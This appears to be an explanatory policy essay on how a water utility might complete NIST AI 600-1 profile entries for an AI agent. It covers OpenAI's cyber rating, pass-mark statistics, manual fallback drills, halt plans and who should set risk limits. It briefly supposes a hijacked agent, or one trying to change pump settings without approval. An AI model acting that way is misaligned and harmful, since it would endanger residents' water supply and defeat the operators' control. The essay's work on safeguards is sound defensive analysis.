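A failure can do more harm at a utility than at many other businesses. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) points out that a failed AI model at a bank might produce an unnecessary fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility could cut off power or water.

There is no finished profile for infrastructure, so the utility could start with AI 600-1. Each suggested action in AI 600-1 has a code, and the table gives the codes for eight of them.

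| Entry | What OpenAI's rating contributes | What the utility has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version and type of access (GV-1.6-003) | The rating for the named model | The version in use and the systems the agent can reach |
| Malicious use and new security weaknesses (GV-1.3-001) | Evidence that the model can find and exploit serious flaws | How an intruder could reach the agent, and what the agent could reach from there |
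| Fallback if the system fails (GV-6.2-006) | A hint that OpenAI may suspend access after suspicious requests | A way to run the pumps by hand |
| Accuracy against known answers (MP-2.3-001) | Nothing | A test on the utility's own records |
| Risks in a new field (MP-4.1-008) | Nothing | A review by people who know the water system |
| Liability and incident reports (GV-6.2-007) | Nothing | Terms in the supplier's contract |
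| Minimum performance for approval (GV-1.3-002) | Nothing | A pass mark |
| Plan to halt the system (GV-1.3-007) | Nothing | Who can stop it, and when they must |

The rating is most useful in the second row. Without repeating OpenAI's hacking tests, the utility can assume that a hijacked agent would be dangerous and keep the agent off the network that controls the pumps. The agent would then read a copy of the sensor data, and a person would enter any new setting.

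The pass mark is harder to set. Suppose the utility replays 300 past situations and the agent never suggests a dangerous setting. If the true rate of dangerous suggestions were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The utility can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, if the past situations resemble future ones. At 20 suggestions a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean a dangerous suggestion roughly every five days.

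That might be acceptable if an experienced operator checks every suggestion, but not if the agent controls the pumps directly. To be equally confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, the utility would need about 30,000 situations without a dangerous suggestion, which would take more than four years at 20 a day. Few utilities could run that test before launch. An easier protection is a separate controller that rejects any setting outside a safe range, whether a person or the agent proposes it.

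The fallback entry can also become less reliable over time. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually replace human labour, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in. A plan to run the pumps by hand is of little use if none of the remaining operators know how, so the utility would need to hold regular drills and record how long a manual takeover takes.

A hospital could complete the same entries with different tests. AI 600-1 gives the example of a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. OpenAI's cybersecurity rating would help the hospital protect its network, but it would not measure how often the model's summaries are wrong.

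### Profiles set no stopping point

The utility would arguably have followed the profile even if it completed every entry, found that its agent makes a dangerous suggestion once a week, recorded that it accepts the risk and went ahead. AI 600-1 calls for minimum performance thresholds and a plan to halt any system that poses "unacceptable negative risk", but the organisation decides what is unacceptable. OpenAI's framework is firmer, at least on paper, because it requires a halt at its Critical threshold.

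AI 800-1 comes closest to a fixed limit in its advice to developers. If a model's safety depends partly on keeping it secret, NIST recommends that the developer build it only once the risk of theft is low enough, and adjust or halt development if that risk rises. If the risk from a deployment remains too high, NIST asks the organisation to consider changing or delaying the deployment.

The argument for this approach is that NIST can't set one limit for every use. An error rate of 1% might be tolerable for an insurer whose clerks check every letter but reckless for an agent that controls a water supply. NIST takes the same view of testing. Its August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), notes that requirements and methods vary significantly between applications. It gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of relying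 on what ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) calls "one-size-fits-all tests".

This is a good argument against a universal number but a weaker one for letting each firm choose its own, because the people who would suffer from a mistake are often not the ones who accept the risk. The utility saves money if the agent works, while residents lose their water if it doesn't. The utility also can't judge every risk well, since it has no biologists or hacking experts to repeat OpenAI's tests. For the risks it can't judge, a limit set by the developer or a regulator makes more sense.

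For the risks it understands, the utility can set its own stopping point in advance and give the final decision to someone who isn't responsible for the project's budget. It might, for example, revoke the agent's access after a single attempt to change a pump setting without approval. NIST's planned infrastructure profile could make such limits easier to enforce if utilities agreed on a common minimum, because a supplier can more easily ignore a demand for test results from one small customer than from a whole industry.
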